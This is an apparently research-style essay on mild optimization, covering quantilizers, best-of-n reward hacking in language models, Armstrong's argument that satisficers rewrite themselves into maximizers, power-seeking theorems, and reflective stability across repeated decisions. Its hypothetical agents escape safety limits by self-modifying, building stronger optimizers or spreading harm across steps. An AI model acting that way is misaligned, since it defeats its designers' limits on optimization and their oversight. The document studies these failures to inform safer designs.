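A maximizer needs only a few bits of output to match a quantilizer. Suppose it reads a numbered list of 1,024 actions drawn from γ and outputs the number of the best one, which a machine then carries out. The chance that none of the actions is in the top 1% is 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or about one in 30,000, so the maximizer almost always gets an action at least as good as the worst one a 0.01-quantilizer might take. Its output takes ten bits, which is 3.4 more than log₂(100).

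The argument in the other direction assumes that γ gives every action with an n-bit description a probability of at least 2^(−(n+d)), for some modest constant d. A distribution over random computer programs can have this property. Under this assumption, a quantilizer with q = 2^(−(n+d)) always samples an action that scores at least as well as the best action with an n-bit description, because that best action has enough probability to fill the top fraction q by itself.

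Much of a quantilizer's ability comes from the reference policy, γ. A complete engine design might take millions of bits to write down. A quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶ contributes only about 20 of them, by picking one design in a million, and γ has to supply the rest.

The equivalence applies only to scores, not to harm. If the list of 1,024 actions is fixed in advance, the maximizer always takes the same action a, and its worst-case expected cost is k/γ(a), which could be enormous. If a fresh random list is drawn each time, the maximizer becomes best-of-1,024 and its expected cost is at most 1,024k. That is still about ten times the limit for the 0.01-quantilizer, because each extra bit doubles the limit. Ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand, even though a constant number of extra bits may seem unimportant when comparing scores.

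Some critics conclude that quantilizing is no better than restricting an AI system's output, an older safety proposal they consider inadequate. This is a good objection to quantilizing over random programs, where a dangerous program with a 20-bit description may be common enough for a quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶ to find it. But it doesn't defeat the proposal in general, because the bound k/q requires only that γ have a small average hidden cost, not that short outputs be safe. A human's habits don't give every short program a substantial probability, so a ten-bit choice among a careful engineer's designs is much safer than one among arbitrary programs.

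### Carey's experiments with games

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the proxy differed from what the designer wanted.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy | What the designer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Stay up and move forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score without trapping the ball between two bumpers |

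Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to copy the demonstrations whose proxy scores were in the top fraction q. Carey compared them with a network that copied all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy. The methods description gives q values from 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

The maximizers earned high proxy scores but did badly at the real task in all three cases. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on Hopper with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than the imitator on Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

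Theory had suggested a different pattern, since quantilizing had a guarantee only on Video Pinball, the one task where the hidden cost could not be negative. However, the networks only approximated the quantilizer's distribution, and the Video Pinball networks did not clearly earn higher proxy scores as q fell, so they may not have learned to select for proxy score at all. With only 380 recordings, a 0.01-quantilizer would have had about four to learn from. On Mountain Car, the proxy score did rise as q fell, but true performance was still below that of imitation.

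The experiments were small, with five training runs per agent. They are good evidence that copying people can avoid the worst tricks a maximizer finds, but much weaker evidence that selecting the best-scoring demonstrations adds anything.

### Over-selection in language models

Researchers now have much more data on selection from language models, where developers often use best-of-n sampling with a reward model as the proxy. The mildness parameter is n, and a larger n means stronger selection. The agent is over-selecting when stronger selection makes the chosen answers worse.

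Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways true quality can change as n grows. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. True quality can also change direction several times as n grows if it goes up and down repeatedly as the proxy score increases, so their claim that it changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward is too strong.

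Khalaf and colleagues tested a deliberately faulty proxy that ranked the top-scoring responses to a prompt in reverse. With only the top 5% reversed, a softer rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring answers earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true reward. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell as n grew, and choosing n well captured the peak. In others, the proxy was so poor that the best option was not to select at all. The larger model makes errors too, so these results concern agreement between two models rather than quality as people would judge it.

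Checking answers against known solutions avoids that problem. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) did this in *From Curiosity to Caution* with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using up to 512 answers per question.

| Set of questions | Accuracy at the best n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

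The drop on the reasoning questions is severe, but these results come from one small language model and mostly from one reward model. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, found over-selection much less often. It examined 13 reward models on five sets of questions (65 pairs), with 32 answers to each question.

Their analysis also applies to quantilizers. Suppose the answers to a question are ranked by score, and V(u) is the average true quality of answers at quantile u. The average quality of best-of-n is the average of V(u) weighted by n·u^(n−1), and the average quality of a q-quantilizer is the plain average of V(u) over the top fraction q, so one set of graded answers is enough to evaluate both. Gui and colleagues report the average quality of the top-scoring eighth of the answers minus the average quality of all of them, which is what a 0.125-quantilizer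 would gain over imitation.

This gain was negative in only six of the 65 pairs, all of which involved writing code. With one of those reward models, accuracy under best-of-n peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. With three others, any selection did harm, and accuracy fell by 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of these three had 340 billion parameters, so a large reward model is not necessarily safe to select with.

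In a separate test, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and varied the input to two reward models. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from sampling among the top 1% of answers.

| What the reward model sees | Tulu | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +5.4 | +8.4 |
| Answer only | −3.1 | +10.1 |
| Answer with the question masked | +4.9 | +8.9 |
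| Answer with a question from elsewhere in the set | +2.3 | +0.5 |

A 0.01-quantilizer would have been useful with either model in the normal format. Tulu's failure in the answer-only format disappeared when a masked question replaced the question, which suggests that the unusual format contributed to the failure. So the same scorer can be suitable for strong selection in one setting and harmful in another that looks almost the same.

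Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how accuracy can rise and then fall. Suppose that the scores of correct and wrong answers both follow normal distributions. If correct answers have a higher average score, mild selection helps. But if the scores of wrong answers vary more, the very highest scores mostly belong to wrong answers. With means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

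n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Suppose that half the answers are correct, that correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Then n* is about 7. A 0.38-quantilizer picks a correct answer 66% of the time, a 0.125-quantilizer 64% of the time and a 0.0026-quantilizer only 26% of the time. If the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores were 1.25 instead, n* would be about 3,000. The safe amount of selection is very sensitive to this standard deviation, which designers can estimate only roughly.

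Accuracy matters far more near the top of the ranking than elsewhere. In simulations, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that a proxy that ranks the best answers in reverse can look acceptable under weak optimization but fail badly under strong optimization. A proxy that ranks only the top 10% correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one once optimization is moderately strong. Designers who can check only some of the scores should check the highest.

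They can also use checked answers to choose n. Gui and colleagues chose n using half of their data and tested it on the other half. This improved accuracy over always using 32 answers by 9.2 percentage points in the six bad pairs and by 0.85 points on average across all 65. A simpler measure, how reliably the reward model ranks correct answers above wrong ones, identified the risky cases almost as well.

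Such tests can only check selection up to the strength that the data allow. A fault confined to the top thousandth of answers has almost no effect until n is in the hundreds, and Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of answers can rule out a decline at values of n larger than the set. With 32 answers to each question, designers can check a 0.125-quantilizer but not a 0.001-quantilizer. For the task that a human completes once in a million attempts, they would have to grade millions of actions for hidden harm as well as success.

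## Does the agent have a reason to build or become a stronger optimizer?

A mild agent offers little protection if it hands its task to a maximizer. A car-painting agent could do this by rewriting its own code, by building a separate planner or by recruiting one that already exists. The requirement that an agent have no incentive to create stronger optimizers can mean at least three things:

- No compulsion: the agent's rule always accepts some option other than creating a maximizer.
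- No permission: the rule never accepts an option that creates a maximizer.
- Low probability: the agent's chance of creating a maximizer stays below some small limit.

An agent that meets the second condition and can still act also meets the other two. The first condition is weak by itself because an agent that never has to create a maximizer might still create one. The third suits agents that choose at random, since they can give an option a tiny probability without ruling it out.

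### How a satisficer can become a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that satisficing does not meet the requirement. His satisficer values paperclips equally, however many it has, and its threshold is 9, so it can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten. Armstrong compares a future in which some agent maximizes U with one in which an otherwise identical agent satisfices it:

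E[U | an agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U | an agent satisfices U].

The maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while the satisficer sometimes makes a different one, which can only lower average utility. Armstrong allows one exception, when other agents punish an agent for being a maximizer.

Therefore, if remaining a satisficer reaches the threshold, becoming a maximizer does too, so satisficing never meets the second condition when self-modification is possible. Armstrong adds that if the satisficer's plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, it is easier for the satisficer to become a maximizer and leave the plan to its new self. He concludes that designers should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless they can program a very good ban on such moves. His conclusion depends on an assumption about which acceptable plans the agent finds first,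 because the inequality implies only that the agent may become a maximizer.

A reader called BruceyB replied with a case where the satisficer has to change. Sally the Satisficer, whose threshold is 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns them down.

Sally knows that she would accept the 9 paperclips, because they meet her threshold. Her expected utility if she remains a satisficer is therefore

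½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5.

A maximizer would turn down the 9 and take the 10, so if she becomes one before the toss, her expected utility is

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Only the second option reaches her threshold, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer. Here, satisficing fails the first condition as well as the second.

Sally has a reason to change even if she would sometimes refuse the first prize. If she would refuse it with probability x, her expected utility is 8.5 + x/2, which reaches 9 only when x = 1. If her threshold were 8.5 or below, she could stay as she is, and if it were above 9, she couldn't reach it even by changing. An agent has a reason to change only when its threshold is higher than the utility it expects from its own future decisions, but no higher than the best it could achieve.

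She could also solve the problem without becoming a maximizer. She could raise her threshold to 10, which would make her refuse the first prize, or she could bind herself to refuse it. The example shows that a satisficer may have to change its rule, but that a small change can be enough.

Sally would not need to rewrite herself if she chose a complete policy before the toss and kept to it. "Refuse the first prize" is the only policy worth 9, so she would follow it, as a maximizer would. Armstrong took this as further support for his view, since such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer in many situations. He added that a satisficer with limited computing power might still rewrite itself as a precaution, in case it could not work out every policy in advance. Another reader pointed out that satisficers and maximizers still differ when several policies reach the threshold, because a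 satisficer can choose any of them.

### Capping the utility or confining it to a range

Several readers objected that Armstrong had given his satisficer, Sally, a maximizer's utility function and then specified separately when she would be content. If she didn't care about paperclips beyond the ninth, they argued, her utility function should stop rising there. With utility capped at 9, satisficing and maximizing both give her 8.5, so she has no reason to switch to maximizing.

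Armstrong replied that an agent that maximizes a capped utility is already a maximizer. He and his critic eventually agreed about how both agents would behave and disagreed only about which one to call a satisficer. The cap removes the incentive to change, but the agent would still never stop working, as in the pink-car example.

The two kinds of agent also treat small chances of huge payoffs differently. Suppose a plan has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise produces none, for an average of ten. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 on the uncapped average accepts the plan. An agent whose utility is capped at 9 values it at only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and would much rather make nine paperclips for certain. The capped agent would therefore lose a great deal of expected utility by turning itself into an uncapped maximizer that takes such gambles.

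Another objection concerned agents with several goals, such as having one pink car and at least $1,000 left in the budget. Maximizing the number of pink cars could use up the money. Armstrong proposed combining the goals into a single function, min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂), where N₁ and N₂ are the two thresholds, and requiring its average to be above zero. A maximizer of the combined function would then be an acceptable successor whenever any agent could meet the requirement. His critic replied that if the list of goals covered hundreds of things people care about, a successor that met all of them would find it harder to neglect the things left off the list. This may well be true, but a longer list makes the agent safer by improving its goal, and mildness was meant to help when the goal is incomplete.

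A more promising suggestion was to give the agent a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. Creating a maximizer is then no longer acceptable if it would make more than 11. Armstrong at first classed this too as a maximizer with a bounded utility function, but he later described a similar agent in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, calling it a doubly bounded satisficer because it has both an upper and a lower bound.

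*Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) explains why the upper bound matters. An ordinary satisficer in effect gives a policy a grade of 1 if its expected utility meets the threshold and 0 otherwise. Since this grade never falls as expected utility rises, the policy with the highest expected utility always gets a grade at least as good as any other. With an upper bound, the grade drops to 0 when expected utility exceeds that bound. If Sally's bounds were 8.25 and 8.75, staying as she is would be acceptable, with an expected utility of 8.5, but becoming a maximizer, with an expected utility of 9, would not.

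Armstrong claims only that this agent doesn't turn into a maximizer directly, and he doesn't consider it useful by itself. An indirect route is easy to construct. Suppose the bounds are 8 and 11 paperclips, a maximizer would make 1,000, and without one there would be none. A machine with a 1% chance of switching on the maximizer produces ten paperclips on average, which is within the bounds. The upper bound rules out creating the maximizer for certain but allows a small chance of creating it.

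### When several options are acceptable

A satisficing rule sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable ones but doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent takes. A low threshold may leave a satisficer with millions of acceptable options, whereas a maximizer rarely faces an exact tie for the best option in practice.

Armstrong later saw this as the real problem with satisficers. He imagines one that needs an expected utility of only 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes a single paperclip. It could press the button and stop. It could also become a paperclip maximizer first, since a paperclip maximizer would press the button too. Or it could send out another machine to turn the universe into cream cheese, then press the button itself. It could also become a maximizer of some unrelated function v. For most choices of v, pressing the button will slightly help either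 v or −v, so a maximizer of one of them would press it.

Rules for breaking the tie create new problems. If the agent has to take the fastest acceptable option, it maximizes speed. Armstrong also tried to design an agent that would keep its expected utility above the threshold at all later times. Such an agent could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because without new information its expected utility would never fall.

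Without a tie-breaking rule, we can't determine whether a satisficer meets the third condition. The probability that it creates a maximizer could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the order in which it considers its options.

### The quantilizer's limit

A quantilizer does have a definite probability of taking each option. Let D be the set of actions that build, recruit or become a stronger optimizer, and let ε be the probability that the reference policy γ takes one of them. The earlier limit on the probability of a catastrophe applies to D as it does to any other set of actions, so

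π(D) ≤ ε/q.

If the reference policy builds a maximizer with probability ε = 10⁻⁶, a 0.01-quantilizer does so with probability at most 10⁻⁴, however well the maximizer would do at the task. MIRI, summarizing Taylor's work, says that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but not an effective way to quantilize. A satisficer needs only a high enough score, which a maximizer can supply, but a quantilizer has to draw its actions with particular probabilities.

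The quantilizer's probability of taking an action in D reaches its limit, ε/q, when every action in D lies within the top fraction q. Armstrong's inequality gives a reason to expect this, since a competent maximizer of U would tend to achieve a very high U. The probability is lower if building an optimizer takes many resources or usually fails. If only half of D's reference probability is in the top fraction, the quantilizer takes an action in D with probability ε/(2q), and if none of it is, the probability is 0.

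The table gives the limit for different reference policies. Where ε/q is 1 or more, the limit has no effect, because no probability can exceed 1.

| How often γ builds a stronger optimizer | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a billion | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Once in a million | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.001 |
| Once in a thousand | 0.01 | 0.1 | No limit |
| One time in 50 | 0.2 | No limit | No limit |

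A painter hardly ever builds a powerful planner, but a software engineer may use optimization programs every day. If the engineer uses one in 2% of cases, and those cases score best, a 0.01-quantilizer based on the engineer will use one every time. The designers' choice of γ therefore matters as much here as it does for hidden costs.

Quantilization also does not favor mild successors. Suppose γ builds a maximizer 0.5% of the time and another quantilizer 0.5% of the time, and both score better than anything else. A 0.01-quantilizer builds each of them half the time. If the maximizer scores higher, a 0.005-quantilizer always builds the maximizer. The only protection against this is that people rarely build maximizers.

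As with any rare harm, repeated runs add to the risk, and designers might rerun the agent until it does something useful. The rarity of optimizers under γ is therefore reassuring only if they are also rare among useful actions. Suppose one in 10,000 actions drawn from γ is useful, and one in a hundred of those builds a maximizer, so that ε is again 10⁻⁶. If all the useful actions are in the top fraction, a 0.01-quantilizer does something useful in 1% of runs. The first useful run then has a 1% chance of building a maximizer, which is a hundred times the limit for a single run.

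### Do retargetable agents tend to seek power?

The limit of ε/q may seem to conflict with *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, where Turner and Tadepalli prove that many kinds of agent, including satisficers and some quantilizers, tend to seek power. In their sense, an agent has power when it could do well on a wide range of possible goals, usually because it can still reach many different outcomes. Building a strong optimizer could be one way to gain power.

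They illustrate the theorem with a simplified game of Pac-Man that has three possible outcomes: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he survives with a cherry, or he survives with an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. For each decision rule, one can count the assignments that make survival more likely than death. The two quantilizers in the table sample from a uniform distribution over the three outcomes.

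| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Utility minimizer | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer with threshold 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Quantilizer with q = 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Quantilizer with q = 2/3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Even an agent that minimizes utility usually survives, because two of the three outcomes require survival. Under all these rules, swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps how likely the agent is to choose them. If one order of utilities leads to death, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's gives two other orders that lead to survival.

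Turner and Tadepalli call such a rule retargetable. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. Suppose that for every utility function that makes the agent favor A, there are n rearrangements that make it favor B, and that different starting functions never share a rearrangement. Then at least n times as many rearrangements make the agent favor B as make it favor A. If building an optimizer opened up 1,000 outcomes for every outcome available without one, at least 1,000 times as many rearrangements would make the agent favor building it as would make it favor not building it.

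They prove this for any rule that chooses using only the options' expected utilities, provided that B contains n copies of A. A copy is made by swapping the labels of outcomes, and the swaps must leave the complete set of options unchanged. It is not enough for B to have more options than A. Suppose A contains one option, which gives outcome 1 for certain, and B contains two, which give a 30/70 and a 70/30 chance of outcomes 2 and 3. If two of the three outcomes are worth 1 and the other is worth 0, a maximizer chooses A in two of the three possible arrangements, because the gambles in B are worth at most 0.7 unless outcomes 2 and 3 are both worth 1.

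The agent must also be able to reach the outcomes in B. Turner and Tadepalli discuss DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm that never learned to leave the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. No change to the rewards could get it to another room, so it was not retargetable in that respect. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

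For satisficers, the proof assumes that the agent picks uniformly at random among the acceptable options, which supplies the tie-breaking rule that satisficing lacks. For quantilizers, it assumes that the reference policy is uniform over the options, each of which is a probability distribution over outcomes. Sampling uniformly from these options is very different from acting at random. Random movements will probably get Pac-Man killed early, but most randomly chosen outcomes require him to stay alive. Turner's announcement of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* describes the assumption as a uniform prior over plans, which readers could easily mistake for random action.

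The uniform distribution also explains why the theorem does not conflict with the ε/q limit. Suppose 999 of 1,000 outcomes require a strong optimizer. Under a uniform reference policy, ε is 0.999, so ε/q is at least 1 for any q up to 0.999 and the limit rules out nothing. But if the reference policy reflects human behavior and gives those 999 outcomes a total probability of 10⁻⁶, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses one of them with probability at most 10⁻⁴ for every utility function. No rearrangement of the utilities then makes this agent favor building the optimizer, so the theorem's conclusion would be false for it.

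The tendency returns if the designers make q so small that the quantilizer maximizes over the options γ allows. The bound ε/q then no longer provides any protection, and the result for maximizers applies if those options have the right symmetry.

Even for the agents it covers, the theorem counts utility functions and does not give the probability that an agent with a particular utility function will seek power. Designers don't choose at random among rearrangements of a utility function, and most rearrangements of a sensible goal would be bizarre. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that several such theorems fail to establish the kind of convergence on power that arguments for existential risk from AI need. The theorem is still a useful warning for mild optimization, because it shows that replacing maximizing with satisficing doesn't remove the tendency to seek power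 if the agent still chooses by expected utility alone. A quantilizer with a human reference policy avoids this tendency by using information about which actions people take.

### What counts as a stronger optimizer?

If the agent's actions produce another optimizer, even as a side effect, Yudkowsky wants that optimizer's power to count toward the agent's total. This applies whether the optimizer arises in the outside world or within the agent's own computations. Otherwise an agent could seem mild because it made little effort itself. He compares this to a clever but lazy person who builds an AI system to do a job because that is less work than doing it.

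The quantilizer's limit extends to side effects in the outside world. Let m(a) be the probability that action a leads to a stronger optimizer, whether or not the agent intended it. Since m is never negative, it can take the place of the hidden cost in the earlier proof, which gives

E_π[m] ≤ E_γ[m]/q.

If human actions accidentally lead to such optimizers one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer's actions do so at most one time in 10,000. The inequality does not cover optimizers that arise inside the agent while it calculates scores or models the reference policy, because these can appear before it chooses an action.

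Yudkowsky's demand also requires a measure of optimizing power, and the obvious candidates give strange results. One candidate is the number of bits of selection a system applies. A planner that picks the best of a million plans applies about 20 bits. Suppose that without a thermostat, a paint shop's temperature each hour would be equally likely to fall anywhere in a 30-degree range, independently of the hour before. A thermostat that keeps it within a one-degree range applies log₂(30) ≈ 4.9 bits an hour, or about 118 bits a day. By this measure the thermostat is a much stronger optimizer, although the planner is far more likely to do something dangerous.

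A measure of general ability would rank the thermostat near the bottom but a human painter above many AI systems, so an agent with a limit based on that measure might be unable to hire someone to paint the car. Counting only optimizers that pursue the agent's own goal would allow the painter but might miss a maximizer of some unrelated function, like those in Armstrong's button example. *Embedded Agency* leaves open the more basic question of what it means for a system that is part of the physical world to optimize a realistic goal there.

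A quantilizer doesn't need such a measure to act, and its limit holds for any definition of D. But the designers need one to estimate ε. If D includes every thermostat and search routine, ε may be 0.3 and the limit is useless. If D includes only systems that could outplan their makers, ε may be 10⁻⁶, but that estimate leaves out any dangerous optimizer the definition excludes.

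## Does the agent still endorse its own rule at later decisions?

Even an agent that never builds another optimizer may come to prefer a different rule for its own later decisions. A harm limit that designers prove for the original rule doesn't cover its replacement. Leaving out a "modify yourself" command may not prevent such a change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) considers agents that are part of their own environment and have versatile actuators, such as arms and fingers. Such an agent can in principle reach its own machinery.

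### Choosing a rule from a menu

Suppose an agent has to choose a rule for all its later decisions. For each available rule r, let W(r) be the proxy utility that the agent now expects if it uses r from then on. The agent's present rule is reflectively consistent if the agent accepts it, and reflectively stable if the agent accepts no other rule.

*Reflective stability* defines stability only "in some regard". For example, a paperclip maximizer that replaces its search algorithm with a faster one is still stable in regard to wanting paperclips. For a mild optimizer, what matters is stability in regard to how hard it optimizes.

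Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.96 from satisficing, 0.97 from meliorizing (switching policies only when doing so raises expected utility) and 0.99 from maximizing. The satisficer's threshold is 0.95.

| Present rule | Accepts satisficing? | Accepts meliorizing? | Accepts maximizing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Consistent, not stable |
| Meliorizer | No | Yes | Yes | Consistent, not stable |
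| Maximizer | No | No | Yes | Consistent and stable |

The satisficer accepts every rule with W(r) ≥ 0.95, which here includes its own, though Sally's case showed that a satisficer's rule can fail its own test. Yudkowsky's main complaint in Arbital is that nothing makes the agent keep satisficing, so an analysis that assumes it does may stop applying. Even an agent that doesn't rewrite itself extensively might create non-satisficing machinery, inside itself or in its surroundings.

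A meliorizer can approve a better meliorizer as its successor. Unlike a satisficer, it rejects any successor that would do worse than it does, but a maximizer would usually do better. If maximizing used so much computing time that W fell to 0.96, the meliorizer would stay as it is. Yudkowsky therefore concludes only that meliorizing doesn't seem stable.

The maximizer's result follows from a short calculation. Suppose the agent will observe o with probability P(o) and then take the action r(o). The value of rule r is

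W(r) = Σ P(o) · E[U | o, r(o)].

A maximizer makes each term as large as possible, so no other rule has a larger sum. Another rule can have the same sum, such as a table that lists the maximizer's choice in every situation it could meet.

The calculation assumes that the agent judges the future by its present utility function. A car-painting agent that judged it by whatever function it would have later could adopt a function that gives every outcome a 1. The calculation also assumes that only the agent's decisions matter, not the rule behind them. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, containing $1,000, untouched. A causal decision theorist, who counts only what an action causes, takes both boxes because the money is already in place, and gets $1,000 if the predictor is accurate. Given the chance before the prediction,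 it would rewrite itself to leave the second box and get $1,000,000, so its rule is not even consistent.

Agents that act only on proofs have a further difficulty. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent that relies on such a system therefore can't approve a successor simply because the successor relies on the same system. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The paper sketches conditions under which expected utility maximizers preserve their properties in their successors. It studies agents that use versions of updateless decision theory, which means they follow the policy that looked best before they made their observations.

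Stability doesn't make a rule desirable. A paperclip maximizer keeps endorsing its rule at later decisions, while a causal decision theorist stops endorsing its own and changes into an agent that arguably reasons better.

### Would a quantilizer keep quantilizing?

A quantilizer gives each option a probability, so the natural question is how likely it is to keep its rule. Let g be the probability that the reference policy γ gives to keeping it. The one-step bound then gives

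probability of changing the rule ≤ (1 − g)/q.

For a 0.1-quantilizer to have at most a 1% chance of changing its rule, g must be at least 0.999.

Designers can't estimate g from records of human behavior, because people are not quantilizers and never decide whether to remain one. They would have to set g themselves, and a high value makes the rule persist for the same reason that a cautious γ makes any unusual action rare. Quantilizing does not itself help the rule persist, since the quantilizer may rank a maximizer first.

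### Ten decisions in a row

Keeping the rule is not enough if its guarantee weakens with each use. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Suppose the painter pours leftover solvent down the drain on one day in ten, independently of other days. This saves time, so it scores higher than anything else the painter does. The drain can handle nine such days, but ten in a row will poison a river. The painter pours solvent on all ten days of a ten-day job with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer each morning pours it every day and is certain to poison the river.

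Each day's choice is at most ten times as likely as it is under γ, but these ratios multiply over a whole history. Write aₜ for the action at step t and hₜ for everything that happened before it. Chance events have the same probability whoever is acting, so they cancel, which leaves

π(history)/γ(history) = Π π(aₜ | hₜ)/γ(aₜ | hₜ) ≤ (1/q)^T.

An agent that uses the same q at every step needs q ≥ B^(−1/T) to keep the ratio for a whole history within B. In the table, B = 10 and scores at each step are assumed to be evenly spread between 0 and 1, so imitation averages 0.5.

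| Decisions | Largest ratio with q = 0.1 every time | q that keeps the ratio at 10 | Average score per decision at that q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.977 | 0.51 |

Over 100 decisions, an agent within the limit is hardly more useful than the painter. Quantilizing over whole histories does somewhat better, because only the total score has to be high. With ten decisions, it averages about 0.66 per decision at the same ratio. In the solvent example, a 0.1-quantilizer over whole histories poisons the river with probability at most one in a billion.

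The limit is much better if the rounds are independent and their costs add up. Let k now be the reference cost of one round. Each round's expected cost is at most k/q, so the total is at most Tk/q, which is only 1/q times the reference policy's limit of Tk. If every pour did 0.1 damage regardless of the others, the painter's expected cost over ten days would be 0.1 and the agent's would be 1.

Designers need a good reason to believe that costs are additive across decisions. Taylor gives the example of a trading system that buys or sells one share each minute, where γ does either with probability ½. Another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the trades spelled out the code of a dangerous AI system, no single trade would be more than twice as likely as under γ, so a limit that assumes additive costs would put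 the agent's expected cost at no more than twice the reference policy's. But the whole sequence would be up to 2^1,000,000 times as likely. Taylor didn't expect separate quantilizers to do this, and thought that quantilizing each decision independently was usually safe. She left open whether a weaker assumption would allow independent quantilizing while ruling out such codes.

### How the later agent departs from the plan

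An agent that limits its ratio over whole histories has trouble endorsing its own later behavior. In Taylor's example, the agent does two independent jobs. In each job it picks a number between 0 and 1 and scores that amount, and γ picks uniformly. With q = 1/8, a quantilizer over the pair samples uniformly from all pairs that total at least 1.5. Its average total is 1.67, and no pair is more than eight times as likely as under γ. If the agent instead quantilizes each job separately, it always picks numbers above 0.875, which raises the average total to 1.875 but makes some pairs 64 times as likely as under γ.

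What the first plan requires in the second job depends on how the first one went.

| First score | How many times likelier than under γ | Allowance left out of 8 | Second score under the plan | Second score with a fresh allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.8 | 10 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.875 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 4 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.875 |
| 0.95 | 3.6 | 2.2 | Above 0.55 | Above 0.875 |

After a first score of 0.95, the plan is to choose from the top 45% of options. An agent that forgets the first job and applies its rule again will choose from the top 12.5%. Following the plan for the first job and then taking a fresh allowance could make a pair of choices 32 times as likely as under γ, which exceeds the agent's limit of 8. So at the start, the agent can't approve a successor that takes a fresh allowance at every step. But that successor would just be reapplying the agent's own starting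 rule, "stay within a ratio of 8 from now on", so the rule is not reflectively consistent.

The later agent also makes a mistake about k. The designers' assumption concerns the average hidden cost over everything γ does from the start. If γ encounters a situation only once in 1,000 jobs, its average hidden cost in that situation could be 1,000k without violating the assumption. An agent that still uses k there is relying on evidence mostly about other situations.

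### Committing to one policy

The agent could instead draw a complete policy from the top fraction q before it starts, then follow that policy to the end without quantilizing again. Its ratio would never grow, so the original limit of k/q would hold for the whole job.

Choosing a whole policy in advance can lose most of the benefit of selection. Suppose the car may arrive with any of 100 equally likely kinds of damage, and the scores of the painter's responses are independent across kinds of damage and spread evenly from 0 to 1. A policy specifies a response to each kind, so its expected score is the average of 100 scores. For a randomly drawn policy, that average is nearly always close to 0.5, and even the top tenth of policies average only 0.55. If the agent instead waits to see the damage and then applies a 0.1-quantilizer, it averages 0.95.

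Both methods make any combination of damage and response at most ten times as likely as under γ, so they have the same harm limit. The committed agent applies its selection to 100 responses but uses only one of them, so waiting is better unless harm depends on what the agent would have done in cases that never arose. That could happen if somebody predicts the agent's responses and reacts to them, as in Newcomb's problem.

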